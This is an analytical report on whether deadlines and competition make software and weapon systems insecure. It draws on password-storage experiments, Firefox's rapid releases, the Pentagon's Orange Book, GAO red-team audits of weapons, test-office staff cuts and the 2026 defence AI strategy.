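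The freelancers could turn the job down, so the groups may have differed from the start. At €100, 12 of 18 accepted when the offer did not mention security, but only 11 of 31 when it did. At €200, 14 of 20 accepted when the offer mentioned security. The freelancers apparently saw security as extra work and wanted more money for it. One asked for another €20 to add it.

The researchers set no deadline, but one freelancer gave lack of time as a reason for putting functionality first. That may have been an excuse, though freelancers on a fixed fee do earn less per hour if they work longer. The freelancers took 3.2 days on average to deliver. When the researchers asked 18 of them to add the missing protection, they took a median of just over three hours. One called it "a piece of cake" and took ten minutes, but he used an outdated function and no salt.

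### Where programmers look for answers

Haste might also affect security through the sources that programmers use. For *You Get Where You're Looking For*, Yasemin Acar and colleagues surveyed 295 developers with apps on Google Play and brought 54 Android developers into a laboratory, according to *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026). Each developer in the laboratory was given four tasks in an unfinished app, such as storing data and making an encrypted connection. Those assigned to use Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, wrote less secure code than those who used official documentation or books.

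A programmer in a hurry may prefer a forum because it offers code to copy. But Acar's team assigned each developer a source, so their result shows the effect of the source but not whether haste drives people to forums. Copied code can also be secure. In the Bonn group's two student studies, everyone who stored passwords securely had copied the code. Among the freelancers, the researchers could trace 16 solutions to the internet, and seven of these used a recommended method.

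### Experiments on the deadline itself

A direct test of how haste affects security would give many programmers the same task and assign their deadlines at random. It would also ask half of each deadline group to write secure code, because extra time may improve security only if programmers know it is required. Good experiments of this kind are hard to find, and none of the studies described here qualifies.

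The Bonn researchers came close to testing the effect of time pressure by accident. In their third pilot they told seven students that the work would take about four to five hours, and eight at most. Students who had not finished after four or five hours became frustrated and gave up, and some handed in insecure code that didn't work. In interviews the students indicated that timing was a major factor. For the main study the researchers announced a full eight hours, and the problem went away. But they also clarified the instructions and raised the pay from €60 to €100, so nobody can tell which change helped.

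In a 2007 contest, nine teams of professional developers had only 30 hours to build a web application. Matthew Finifter and David Wagner later examined the code and found that the teams almost never used their frameworks' built-in support for storing passwords. But every team had the same deadline, so the contest can't show whether haste was the reason. The students in Bonn also ignored such support, with hours to spare.

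Far more research exists on deadlines and the general quality of software. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019) reviewed 102 papers and found that most of the high-quality studies reported faster work and lower quality under time pressure. *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017) lists findings that programmers introduce more bugs near deadlines and that experienced workers suffer less from the pressure. Some of those bugs are probably vulnerabilities, so this research indirectly supports Kallberg's claim. It provides less evidence about protections that programmers never thought to include.

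Time pressure can also arise without competition. According to the 2019 review, its usual cause seems to be underestimating the work, which a firm with no competitors can do too. *Video Game Development in a Rush* (2019) cites a theoretical model in which a tight deadline may even improve quality. This could happen when the deadline is so unrealistic that missing it carries no penalty, so developers have no reason to cut corners to meet it.

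### What developers say about themselves

Surveys reach more people than experiments, but developers' accounts of their own security practices are not very reliable. In the questionnaire after the freelancer study, 30 people said they store passwords securely even when nobody asks them to, but 14 of them had just submitted insecure code. Naiakshina and her co-authors therefore warned against relying on an earlier survey of 228 app developers, half of whom said they stored data securely.

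The same doubt applies when developers blame the schedule, since a deadline is a more respectable excuse than carelessness. A sponsor's interest is another reason for doubt. For example, IBM, which sold security products, sponsored a 2015 Ponemon Institute survey on mobile app security. Independent research points to more than one cause. *Security Incentivization* (2026) lists too little time, too little money and a failure to understand security among the known obstacles to secure code. *Is Secure Coding Education in the Industry Needed?* (2021) cites a study that concluded developers are highly motivated to write secure software.

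Interviews are more useful when researchers can compare the answers with the person's code. Some students in Bonn assumed that a real company would have a supervisor or security expert to handle security. Ten of the freelancers thought the client should put security in the task description, and a few said this even though the client had done so. This is a warning for buyers who rely on performance specifications, as the Pentagon does.

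### The honeymoon after a release

If haste leaves easy flaws in a product, people should find many of them soon after its release. Ordinary bugs follow this pattern, with most reports coming early and fewer as time passes. To test whether vulnerabilities do the same, a team led by Sandy Clark of the University of Pennsylvania examined 700 releases of 38 popular programs, including Windows, Firefox and the Apache web server (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010, *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*).

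For each release, they compared the time from release to the first publicly reported vulnerability with the time from that report to the second. If a browser came out on 1 January and vulnerabilities were reported on 1 May and 1 July, the first interval would be 120 days and the second 61. Because the first interval is longer, the browser would have had what the researchers called a honeymoon.

The wait for the first vulnerability was longer than the wait between the first and second in 431 of the 700 releases, or 62 percent. The median wait for the first was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54, rising to 1.8 for major releases. If people found vulnerabilities at random and at a steady rate, the first wait would be longer in about half of releases, so the effect is moderate. But a rush of easy discoveries would have pushed the share below half.

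In 77 percent of cases, the first vulnerability that people found also affected an earlier version of the program. Clark and her colleagues concluded that, soon after a release, attackers' familiarity with the code matters more than its quality. New code may have many flaws, but nobody is familiar with it yet.

The honeymoon weakens one argument for Kallberg's claim, because new products do not generally have a burst of vulnerability discoveries. But it does not show that hurried products are secure, since they can have honeymoons too, and a firm that ships bad code may look careful for its first three months.

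Early vulnerability counts can be misleading, as Microsoft's reforms after the Gates memo show. Windows Vista, which Microsoft developed under its new security rules, had 66 vulnerabilities in its first year, 45 percent fewer than its predecessor, Windows XP, had in the same period (119). XP was about six years old by then, and Vista's total was more than twice the 28 that XP had in its own first year. However, many more people were probably looking for flaws in Windows by the time Vista was released.

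### Firefox every six weeks

Mozilla's change to the Firefox release schedule allows a better comparison. Previously, a version had spent up to a year in early testing and another year in later testing. From June 2011, Mozilla released a new version every six weeks. Each added an average of 290,000 lines of code and removed 160,000.

For the many organisations that did not want a new browser every six weeks, Mozilla maintained an extended-support version for about a year at a time, changing little in it except to fix serious security flaws. *Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis and colleagues, 2014) compared the two over the period when both were available. It counted 465 disclosed vulnerabilities in the rapid releases. All but 45 of these also affected the extended-support versions, which had no others. The rapid releases therefore had only about 11 percent more known vulnerabilities, although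 far more of their code had changed.

The researchers also compared Firefox before and after the switch. The average number of vulnerabilities disclosed in six weeks rose from 22 to 30, an increase of more than a third, which they did not consider substantial. The rise could be chance, because the number in a single six-week period varied from none to more than 70. Most of the vulnerabilities came from older code. On average, only 3 percent of those affecting a rapid release were in its new code and became known while it was the current version.

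This study is weaker evidence about haste than it looks. Mozilla made each extended-support version by taking a rapid release and freezing its features. Both kinds of release therefore contained code written in six-week cycles, and they differed mainly in whether Mozilla kept adding features. The researchers also stopped collecting data soon after version 20 came out, before people had much time to find flaws in the newest code.

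*On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (Mantyla, Khomh and colleagues, 2013) points out that rapid releases leave less time for testing and fixing bugs. It cites early research in which rapid releases fixed a smaller proportion of reported bugs than traditional ones did.

### A rushed first release and a quick update

The Firefox schedule was fast, but it may have reduced the pressure on individual programmers. When a new version comes out once a year, a feature that misses the date waits another year, so its developers have a strong reason to push it in unfinished. With a release every six weeks, they can wait for the next one. The blog post *Rapid releases and security* describes this effect at Mozilla. Its author thought the new schedule had helped security overall, partly because reviewers could look at features earlier instead of facing twenty reviews in one month. Mozilla also claimed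 that small, frequent releases improved quality, though it was judging its own policy.

New code also spent about 18 weeks in development and testing before it reached ordinary users, because Mozilla worked on several versions at once. Frequent releases therefore don't necessarily mean hurried work, since a firm can review code carefully and still release software every six weeks. Software released only once in five years can also be rushed in its final month.

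A first release has risks that later updates to a browser don't, because it locks in basic choices that other products soon depend on. An update can correct mistakes in the previous version if customers install it. The Pentagon's 30-day model updates might therefore improve or harm security, depending on how much checking happens in the 30 days and whether the updates include fixes.

### Competition and the speed of repairs

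Competition may push firms to release products early and also to fix them quickly. Arora and colleagues studied the second possibility in a 2010 paper by looking at flaws that several vendors shared, as can happen when different products include the same faulty component. Customers can compare these vendors, so one that has not released a patch looks worse once a rival has. The study separated the influence of rivals from that of vendors in other markets with the same flaw, and found evidence that both affected how long a patch took.

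Jo (2024), in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, studied web browsers, which are free to users and make money from advertising. Browser makers responded faster to vulnerabilities when there was less competition, with a few firms holding more of the market. The effect was smaller when the vendor was very dominant. Perhaps a browser maker with many users has more to lose from an attack and more money to spend on preventing one.

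Neither study measured how many flaws the products had when they came out. A firm that patches within a week may be conscientious, or it may be quick because it has had to fix many flaws.

### Why the results disagree

Time pressure lowers quality in most of the good general studies of deadlines, but releasing Firefox every six weeks hardly changed the number of known vulnerabilities. These findings can both be true, as an invented example shows. Suppose the new code in a hurried version contains 40 vulnerabilities, the new code in a careful version contains 20, and people find 5 percent of them in six weeks. They would find two in the hurried version and one in the careful one. Disclosures in Firefox averaged 30 every six weeks and varied widely, so nobody would notice one more. The new code could have twice as many vulnerabilities, and it would take years for the difference to show.

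The password experiments do not fit the economic models very well either, because most of the students who stored passwords in plain text had not weighed the risk. They did not think security was part of the job. This supports the columnists in Communications of the ACM, who blamed a lack of understanding.

But each of these programmers worked alone on a task written by someone else. In a company, a manager decides what the task includes, and the experiments show that much depends on whether it includes security. A manager might leave security out to save a few hours in a race with a rival, or might never think of it even without a rival, and the programmer would receive the same instructions either way.

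## The Pentagon's attempt to buy secure computers in the 1980s

In the 1980s the Pentagon asked the American computer industry for secure computers. It published detailed criteria, and government teams checked manufacturers' products against them. Few firms built the most secure kinds, and few customers bought them.

### Secrets on a shared computer

The problem began with time-sharing, which in the 1960s let several people use one computer at once from separate terminals. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command mostly flew ordinary cargo and passengers but occasionally had a secret mission. By 1970 it wanted to plan both on the same computers and let staff without security clearance use them. A Pentagon task force reported that year that no existing technology could do this safely, and that commercial software was unlikely to help because manufacturers had not included security controls.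 Steven Lipner, who worked on the problem for the Air Force's technical advisers and later for a computer manufacturer, recounts the task force's findings in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015).

A second panel, in 1972, was more alarmed. Testers had broken into every system they tried, and the panel estimated that the lack of secure shared computers cost the Air Force $100 million a year (MacKenzie and Pottinger, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, 1997). The panel proposed a security kernel, a program that checks every request for data and is small enough for experts to examine completely.

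The Air Force started building such a system with Honeywell, but the funding collapsed in 1976, largely because some senior officials believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving. Steve Walker soon took charge of computer security policy at the Pentagon. Under his approach, the Pentagon would publish criteria for manufacturers to meet in what he called "their normal product", rather than commission special military machines. The Pentagon was therefore relying on COTS products for computer security about fifteen years before Perry's 1994 memorandum.

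### From D to A1

The Pentagon published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, in August 1983. The revised version, which became a military standard, dates from December 1985, according to the American standards agency NIST (1985). The table combines a summary of the Orange Book's classes from the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) with Lipner's count of evaluations.

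| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None (for products that fail the higher classes) | – |
| C1 | Users can protect their data from one another | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins and a record of security events | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels on data, with rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | The same rules for everything in the system, and a search for hidden leaks | 6 |
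| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse and test | 5 |
| A1 | Formal, mathematical checking of the design | 4 |

Some products appear more than once because manufacturers submitted new versions.

The most important step was from C2 to B1. Suppose an analyst with Top Secret clearance runs a program that, without her knowledge, copies her report into a file everyone can read. A C2 system allows this, because users decide who may see their files and the program acts with her authority. In a B1 system, the report has a Top Secret label, and the system blocks the program from copying it into a file that people with lower clearance can open.

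Evaluators also checked whether a new file could contain remnants of one that somebody else had deleted. A draft of the Orange Book listed IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes, as a likely C2 product, but RACF was rated only C1 in 1984. Lipner found no official explanation, but people at the time said RACF missed C2 because it didn't follow the rule on deleted data, which IBM's engineers thought would slow the computer too much. A competing product followed the rule and earned C2. If this account is right, IBM left out a known protection to keep the computer fast, rather than to meet a release date.

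Evaluators and manufacturers argued over other requirements in an online forum that accumulated more than 2,500 entries. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also wanted much more design documentation for the lower security classes than manufacturers thought the Orange Book required. Firms hired people to write it to satisfy the evaluators, but the programmers did not work from it.

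To earn an A1 rating, a manufacturer had to show mathematically that its design obeyed the security rules, but not that the finished program followed the design. Verifying the program itself was hardly feasible. In one early project, highly trained specialists verified two to six lines of code a day. At that rate, one specialist would need 33 to 100 working years to verify 50,000 lines, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists.

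Two experts in automated proof called the compromise a "travesty of mathematical proof", since a proof about the design does not apply to a program that departs from it. Peter Neumann of SRI defended it, arguing that errors in the design mattered most, and that by the time anyone had evaluated a system, its manufacturer would be three or four versions ahead.

Evaluations could take years. Work on Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military data network, began in 1984. Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation.

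### Digital's VAX kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation came close to selling an A1 system for its VAX computers. It conceived the project in 1981, judged it feasible in 1982 and had a research prototype running by 1984. Full tests outside the company did not begin until late 1989, and Digital cancelled the project in 1990.

MacKenzie and Pottinger drew on the designers' own retrospective and on interviews. The designers were confident that the kernel could earn an A1 rating, and this was a reasonable hope, though the kernel did not achieve one. They described the outside tests as highly successful. But they never finished the formal description of the design, which would have been more than 12,000 lines, and one of them admitted that the mathematical work and the programming never fitted together as well as they should have.

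By the time of the outside tests, the VAX model the kernel ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer ones. Many customers had also moved from shared computers to desktop workstations. To save time, Digital had left out support for Ethernet, the usual way of connecting computers in an office, and potential customers complained. Digital had kept the security, unlike the hurried developers in Kallberg's account, who leave it out.

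Lipner, the manager who cancelled the kernel, concluded that Digital would lose less by stopping than by selling an unprofitable product, and that sales would never cover the cost of bringing it up to date. American export controls made matters worse by restricting sales of systems in the top two classes, even to close NATO allies. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential customers.

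Lipner has an obvious interest in defending his decision, but other firms had similar experiences. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original version of SCOMP, the first system to reach A1, and never broke even on it. When Honeywell moved SCOMP to newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent compared with B3, so the company settled for B3. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, an operating system for personal computers, but later stopped selling it and gave it to Walker's consulting firm. Lipner later moved to Microsoft, where he created the Security Development Lifecycle.

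### "C2 by '92"

With so few products in the higher classes, the government turned to a lower one, C2. On 15 July 1987 NTISSC, a federal committee, issued its *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection*. The policy gave agencies and their contractors five years to bring a shared computer up to C2 if its users were not all allowed to see the same classified or sensitive information. It became known as "C2 by '92".

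The policy had a generous exception. An agency could excuse a system if the protection would be too expensive or technically unsound, or would keep the system from meeting operational needs in time. The agency's own approving authority made the decision and needed no outside approval, but it had to give its reasons in writing and propose other remedies. The head of the agency had to keep working towards ending the exception, but the policy named no penalty.

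Manufacturers responded, but most of the evaluations they completed came too late for the deadline. They completed 24 across all classes in the eight years to 1991 and 52 in the seven years from 1992, with a peak of 17 in 1994. The Navy published the Naval Information Systems Management Center's *Controlled Access Protection (CAP) Guidebook* (1992) in August 1992, a month after the five-year deadline.

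Lipner thinks the policy worked partly because most manufacturers had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, so an agency could hardly buy an unevaluated commercial one. Enforcement therefore mattered less at C2 than in the higher classes, where customers could easily buy something cheaper and less secure. A person in the industry told MacKenzie and Pottinger that government tenders would imply strong security requirements, which officials then "waived, watered down". Neither history includes a count of how often this happened.

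### Why the most secure systems did not sell

One explanation is that the market moved faster than the evaluators. A computer that stays competitive for five years is out of date when it goes on sale if its evaluation takes all five. But this doesn't fit the VAX kernel very well, because Digital spent eight years getting it to outside tests and gave up before it had a rating. A quicker evaluation could have shortened only the last part of that time.

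Another explanation is that the government did not buy what it had asked for. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which security made products late and expensive, so agencies bought ordinary ones, and low sales kept the price of secure ones high. The cost of security work per copy, like that of a patch, depends on how many copies are sold. If the work cost a hypothetical $30 million, it would add $1 million to the cost of each copy if the firm sold 30, but $10,000 if it sold 3,000. By reducing sales, waivers could make a secure product unaffordable even for agencies that still wanted it.

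Lipner took a slightly different view, concluding that the government was too small a market to fundamentally change how manufacturers built their products. If he is right, stricter enforcement would have increased sales of secure systems but might still not have made them part of the ordinary product range. The histories don't show how large a market stricter enforcement would have created, so they are not enough to determine whether weak enforcement or market size mattered more.

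The criteria may also have required the wrong protections. The National Research Council's report found that the criteria emphasised secrecy too much for many commercial customers, paid too little attention to the integrity of data, and rewarded no security features beyond those on the list. A bank, for example, worries more about somebody altering an account balance than about somebody reading it, and has no Top Secret files to label. According to Lipner, it was evident by 1990 that commercial customers did not need the labels and would not use them. Walker's plan had depended on these customers to share the cost of security with the military.

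The military had trouble with labels as well. The Naval Research Laboratory tried a label-based system for military email and found it almost unusable. Designers could make such systems practical by exempting certain trusted programs from the rules, but each exemption weakened the mathematical guarantee.

Computers were also becoming part of networks. Schaefer, who contributed to the Orange Book, acknowledges in the retrospective *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the book's classes were explicitly for standalone computers. The government published a supplement for networks in 1987, but the National Research Council still thought the criteria barely addressed networks. Blacker's developers repeatedly had to return to first principles because a network did not fit the model.

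This third explanation accounts best for the difference between the classes. If slow evaluation or weak enforcement had been the whole problem, C2 should have done badly too. But C2 mostly required features that a manufacturer could include in the product it sold to everyone, while B2 and above required a different design that few other customers wanted. The National Research Council put only part of the blame on the criteria. Its chapter *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well* also discusses customers' lack of awareness, and its report called for a new organisation for information security.

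### Buying what everyone else bought

Digital had cancelled its kernel four years before Perry's 1994 memorandum, so the memorandum did not cause this failure. But the wider turn to commercial products made it less likely that anybody would pay for another attempt. MacKenzie and Pottinger connect that turn with the end of the Cold War, when falling defence budgets made systems built specially for the military look very expensive.

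Microsoft's Windows NT became increasingly common in the military. It had a C2 rating, but as of summer 1996 the rating applied only to a computer with no network connection and with its floppy disk drives disabled. Most offices would have had little use for such a computer. A buyer could therefore choose a product with the required rating and lose the assurance by connecting the computer to a network.

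The international Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book at the end of the 1990s. Around then, independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial products, and Lipner reports that evaluated products did no better under attack than others. In 2014 the American body responsible for evaluations decided that examining whole operating systems did not improve security enough to justify the cost. In *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), Anderson thought most people by then would find it quaint to trust a device because a laboratory had tested it five years earlier. Products now change every month, so he put more weight on how long and how carefully the manufacturer will keep fixing them.

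The Pentagon had some influence on ordinary products. Most large manufacturers sought C2 ratings, and the access controls and other features that C2 required are now common. Lipner leaves open whether manufacturers would have added them anyway. They might well have, because companies with shared computers also need to keep employees out of one another's files. Other customers clearly showed little demand for the higher classes. Honeywell, IBM and Digital all built systems for those classes, then cut back or gave up when the orders did not come.

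## Audits and tests of weapon systems

Weapon programmes are a useful test of Kallberg's claim because most are slow. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US government programmes for Congress, has estimated in recent years that major programmes take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. Regulations govern every stage, the buyer can inspect the design, and the buyer's own troops suffer if the weapon fails. If haste were the main reason for insecure technology, these weapons should be fairly secure.

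### An hour to get in, a day to take control

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) drew on reports of Pentagon tests carried out between 2012 and 2017. Red teams, testers who attack a system with its owner's permission, tried to break into weapons in the later stages of development. They found flaws that threatened the weapon's mission in nearly all the major programmes tested.

A team would usually get into one part of the system and then move through the rest, gaining more privileges as it went. One two-person team got in within an hour and had full control within a day. Another took over the operators' terminals, so it could watch their screens live, disrupt the system and see how the operators reacted. A third displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue.

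Testers needed little skill for most of these attacks. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons contained commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which the testers looked up online. Another system gave administrators more powers than ordinary users, but its internal messages were unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it. In some cases, just scanning a system to see what was on it made parts of it shut down.

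Operators often failed to notice the test teams. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it deliberately made its activity conspicuous. When a team rebooted one system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because that system often crashed for no apparent reason. Another system's alarm correctly detected the intruders, but it was always red, so people had stopped looking at it.

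Some programme offices already knew about the flaws. One test report found that only 1 of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment had been fixed, and the testers used the same flaws to take control of the system again. Officials said they had found a solution and blamed the contractor for failing to apply it. In another test, the team exploited ten flaws that earlier assessments had identified. These are two tests, and GAO gave no figure for the share of known flaws left unfixed across programmes.

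### Whether the tests were fair

GAO also interviewed officials from nine programme offices. Many believed their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity test. They cited the protections they had installed. Others had seen test results but thought them unrealistic, because the testers had more access and design information than an enemy would have.

The testers replied that their extra information makes up for having less time and money than an enemy. Most tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system. A foreign intelligence service could spend years on the same weapon. One test official objected to using the nine-second password as a measure of security, since an attacker with months to work would hardly care whether a password took hours or days to break.

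The officials' objection has some merit where a team needed design documents to find an obscure flaw, but much less where the flaw was a default password that anybody can look up. The tests also left out many things that an enemy might attack. One contractor's company network was off limits, although the weapon depended on it. The tests that GAO reviewed generally did not target industrial control systems, which run the engines and fire suppression on some ships. GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably knew about only a fraction of its weapons' vulnerabilities.

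GAO's findings could also overstate how insecure weapons in service are. GAO reviewed selected test reports, withheld the names of the weapons, and warned that its examples did not apply to every system. A programme could fix a flaw before the weapon entered service, which is one purpose of testing it.

### Why the programmes neglected security

According to GAO, the Pentagon for many years concentrated on protecting office networks and ordinary computer systems, such as those used for accounting. Until around 2014, it put little emphasis on security when buying weapons. Its main policy on requirements did not require programmes to include resistance to cyberattack among a weapon's most important capabilities, which shape the design and are used by officials to judge progress. Many current weapons therefore began without any high-level security requirement. Some programme offices then tried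 to avoid security tests by arguing that they had not been given a requirement to meet.

Test officials said that many people in the Pentagon did not believe cybersecurity applied to weapons, even though GAO had warned in 1996 that attackers had seized control of entire defence systems, some of which supported weapons. Programme officials thought their weapons were safer than other computers because the weapons usually had no direct internet connection, but an attacker can also get in through a radio or radar receiver.

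### Contracts that mentioned fungus

Three years later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) examined the contracts for five programmes: a radar, an anti-jamming device, a ship, a ground vehicle and a missile. The Pentagon had awarded three of the contracts without any cybersecurity requirements. GAO could not judge how complete the requirements were in the other two, because one contract's requirements were classified and the other contract covered only an initial design.

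The Pentagon later added requirements to three of the contracts. One received a detailed list, but the other two received general statements that the system should follow the department's cybersecurity policies. Contractors told GAO that they often saw phrases such as "be cyber resilient" and could not tell from them what to build.

The same contracts could be precise about other things. One specified how much vibration the system had to withstand on a jet and on a propeller aircraft, and set requirements for dust, sand and fungus. Another set a standard for fuel efficiency and described the terrain and speed for the government's test. In its own guidance, the Pentagon warns, "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it." Yet when it awarded the five contracts, none included a method for checking that the cybersecurity requirements had been met.

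Under Perry's performance specifications, the buyer has to describe the result it wants, and resistance to attack is harder to describe than fuel efficiency or speed. A vehicle that must reach 60 miles an hour and reaches only 55 has failed, but no equally simple figure defines how well it must resist a hacker. One programme office tried to specify results rather than particular protections, but could not agree terms with its contractor.

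The five contracts date from 2015 and 2016, after the Pentagon had issued a new policy on cybersecurity risk but before the individual services had explained in detail how to apply it. By 2021 there was some progress. All five programmes had tested their security during development or planned to, and one had changed its design as a result. But 14 of the 42 major programmes in GAO's 2020 annual assessment had not completed a single cybersecurity assessment. Because the five programmes were chosen deliberately, they cannot represent the rest. GAO also thought it too soon to say whether the changes would make weapons more secure.

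### The Predator's open video link

The Predator drone is the best-known case of a weapon whose owner knowingly left it insecure. In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported, in *Insurgents Hack U.S. Drones*, that American forces in Iraq had found recordings of Predator video on militants' laptops. The drones sent the video unencrypted, and the militants had captured it with a program that cost about $26. The video could warn them that they were under surveillance, but there was no evidence that they had taken control of a drone.

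The Pentagon had known about the open link since the war in Bosnia in the 1990s. Officials told the newspaper that the department had assumed local adversaries would not know how to exploit it. They also said that fixing it would have caused delays and raised the price, and some worried that encryption would make it harder to share video quickly with allies. Adding encryption later meant upgrading the drones and much of the network between them and their operators.

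Time pressure was at least part of the reason here, since adding a known protection would have caused delay. But there were several reasons, including that the Pentagon had underestimated its enemy, and time pressure cannot easily explain why the link was still open more than ten years later.

### Old decisions in slow programmes

A long programme can make a weapon less secure. Suppose a programme began in 2003 and its weapon first faced a red team in 2015. The engineers would have chosen the computers, the radio links and the way the parts communicate at a time when few people in the Pentagon thought anyone would hack a weapon. After 12 years of careful work, they might still have delivered a design with no defence against attacks that had become common in the meantime.

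Correcting such a design is also slow. Officials from one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install software patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months. They had good reason to be careful, because a patch that crashes an aircraft's software may kill the crew. Some weapons can receive new software only when they return to particular bases. The retrofit also has to protect newer weapons that exchange data with the older weapon.

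So programmes can neglect security even when they are slow and face no race to market. Haste may still do harm, but GAO did not compare fast programmes with slow ones, and its reports do not record what was cut to meet deadlines. A programme that took 12 years may have been planned for eight, with its managers under pressure to finish throughout the last four. Counting the programmes with at least one serious flaw would not show whether haste made security worse, because nearly all the tested programmes had one. The count would look almost the same even if fast programmes had ten times as many flaws each.

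### The test office's latest results

The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), judges whether weapons work before troops depend on them. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers the year to September 2025. DOT&E assessed the survivability of 12 systems, meaning how well they withstand attack of any kind, and judged six survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable. Those that fell short did so mainly because they were vulnerable to cyberattack.

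This is a higher share than in the previous nine years, when the office judged 40 of 132 systems survivable, or 30 percent. But with only 12 systems, the difference could be due to chance. If the underlying rate had stayed at 30 percent, a group of 12 would do at least this well about one time in eight. The office also assesses different weapons each year, so this group may have been easier to protect.

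DOT&E found the testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, about the same proportion as in earlier years. The limitations still included networks or subsystems that cyber testers were not allowed to attack. Another was the lack of operational testing before early fielding. In 10 of the year's 28 reports, DOT&E could not judge at least one of the qualities it assesses, because early fielding and early tests had not produced enough data. This is a more direct effect of speed than anything in the 2018 audit, and it leaves commanders with weapons whose weaknesses nobody has measured.

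Much of the detail is secret, so outsiders can count the verdicts but often cannot see what went wrong or why. The results for the cyber defences of the F-22 fighter's data link, for example, are in a classified report, and the office planned another for the Air Force's new MH-139A helicopter.

This record also contains little about AI. Most of the programmes in the annual report are aircraft, ships, vehicles, missiles and radars, and the tests of 2012 to 2017 predate the current generation of AI models. According to *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025), the test office admitted in its previous annual report that the Pentagon's testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for evaluating weapons against emerging technologies, including AI. That was in January 2025, before the office lost most of its civilian posts.

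### Fewer testers and more fast-track weapons

In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, ordered the test office to cut its staff by more than half. His reasons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, were that some of its work was redundant or not required by law and that the office slowed the delivery of weapons. Former senior defence officials thought the cuts might speed up delivery, but at the risk of losing independent oversight.

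GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) counted the office's authorised civilian posts before and after the order:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
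| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The cyber assessment team had nearly returned to its old size by January, while the land warfare team had recovered only one of the 15 posts it lost. These figures exclude military staff and contractors. When the office stopped work on a support contract, its staff had trouble getting test data for about two months.

The office also shortened the list of programmes it oversees, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Even so, the remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to follow, or programmes in kinds of warfare they did not know well. They feared that troops would receive weapons with unrecorded shortcomings. If that happens, the number of known flaws could fall while the weapons become less secure, and a later audit based on test reports would not reveal the decline in security.

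The annual report's survivability figures are a poor measure of these cuts' effects, because the reporting year began about eight months before Hegseth's order and evaluations often use data from earlier tests.

The staff were particularly worried about the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast-track route that lets programmes skip some of the usual steps. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the test office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on this route, or about 14 percent. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 specifically to oversee more of them.

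The other 95 or so may still have been tested, since the armed services have their own test organisations. It is also unclear how much of the gap is due to the cuts, because there is no comparable figure from before May 2025. But independent testing matters, because programme officials in 2018 were confident about weapons that outside testers could take over with a password from the internet. The test office's staff told GAO that the services might use the fast-track route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests, but did not say that this had happened. GAO asked whether explicit requirements are needed to ensure that the office oversees fast-track programmes in some form.

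## Orders and programme records on defence AI since 2025

On 9 January 2026, a little over seven months after he ordered the cuts to the test office, Hegseth issued the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), which set out how he wanted the Pentagon to buy and use AI. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors, describes it as one of three memoranda issued that day on AI, data and innovation. Hegseth called military AI a race and told his officials that "speed wins". His order meant that the buyer was adding to the time-to-market pressure that usually comes from rival sellers.

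### What the January strategy rewards

Hegseth told the Pentagon's central AI office to arrange with vendors to get the latest models to military users within 30 days of public release. He made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models because he did not want the armed forces using models that were months or years old.

The 30 days start at the public release. Suppose a vendor releases a model on 1 March and needs 45 days to adapt it to military networks and test it there. The vendor can meet the target by cutting 15 days of work or by starting 15 days before the release. The target therefore doesn't force anyone to test less. But the model may still be changing during those 15 days, and the testers might then have to repeat part of their work.

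The strategy also created seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil and the Agent Network for battle management. Project leaders report monthly on deployment speed and the length of each improvement cycle. The AI office ranks a wider group of projects "by speed and impact", and future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for the mission. Hegseth also ordered benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models, as another primary criterion for buying them. The strategy's unclassified text includes no measure of security.

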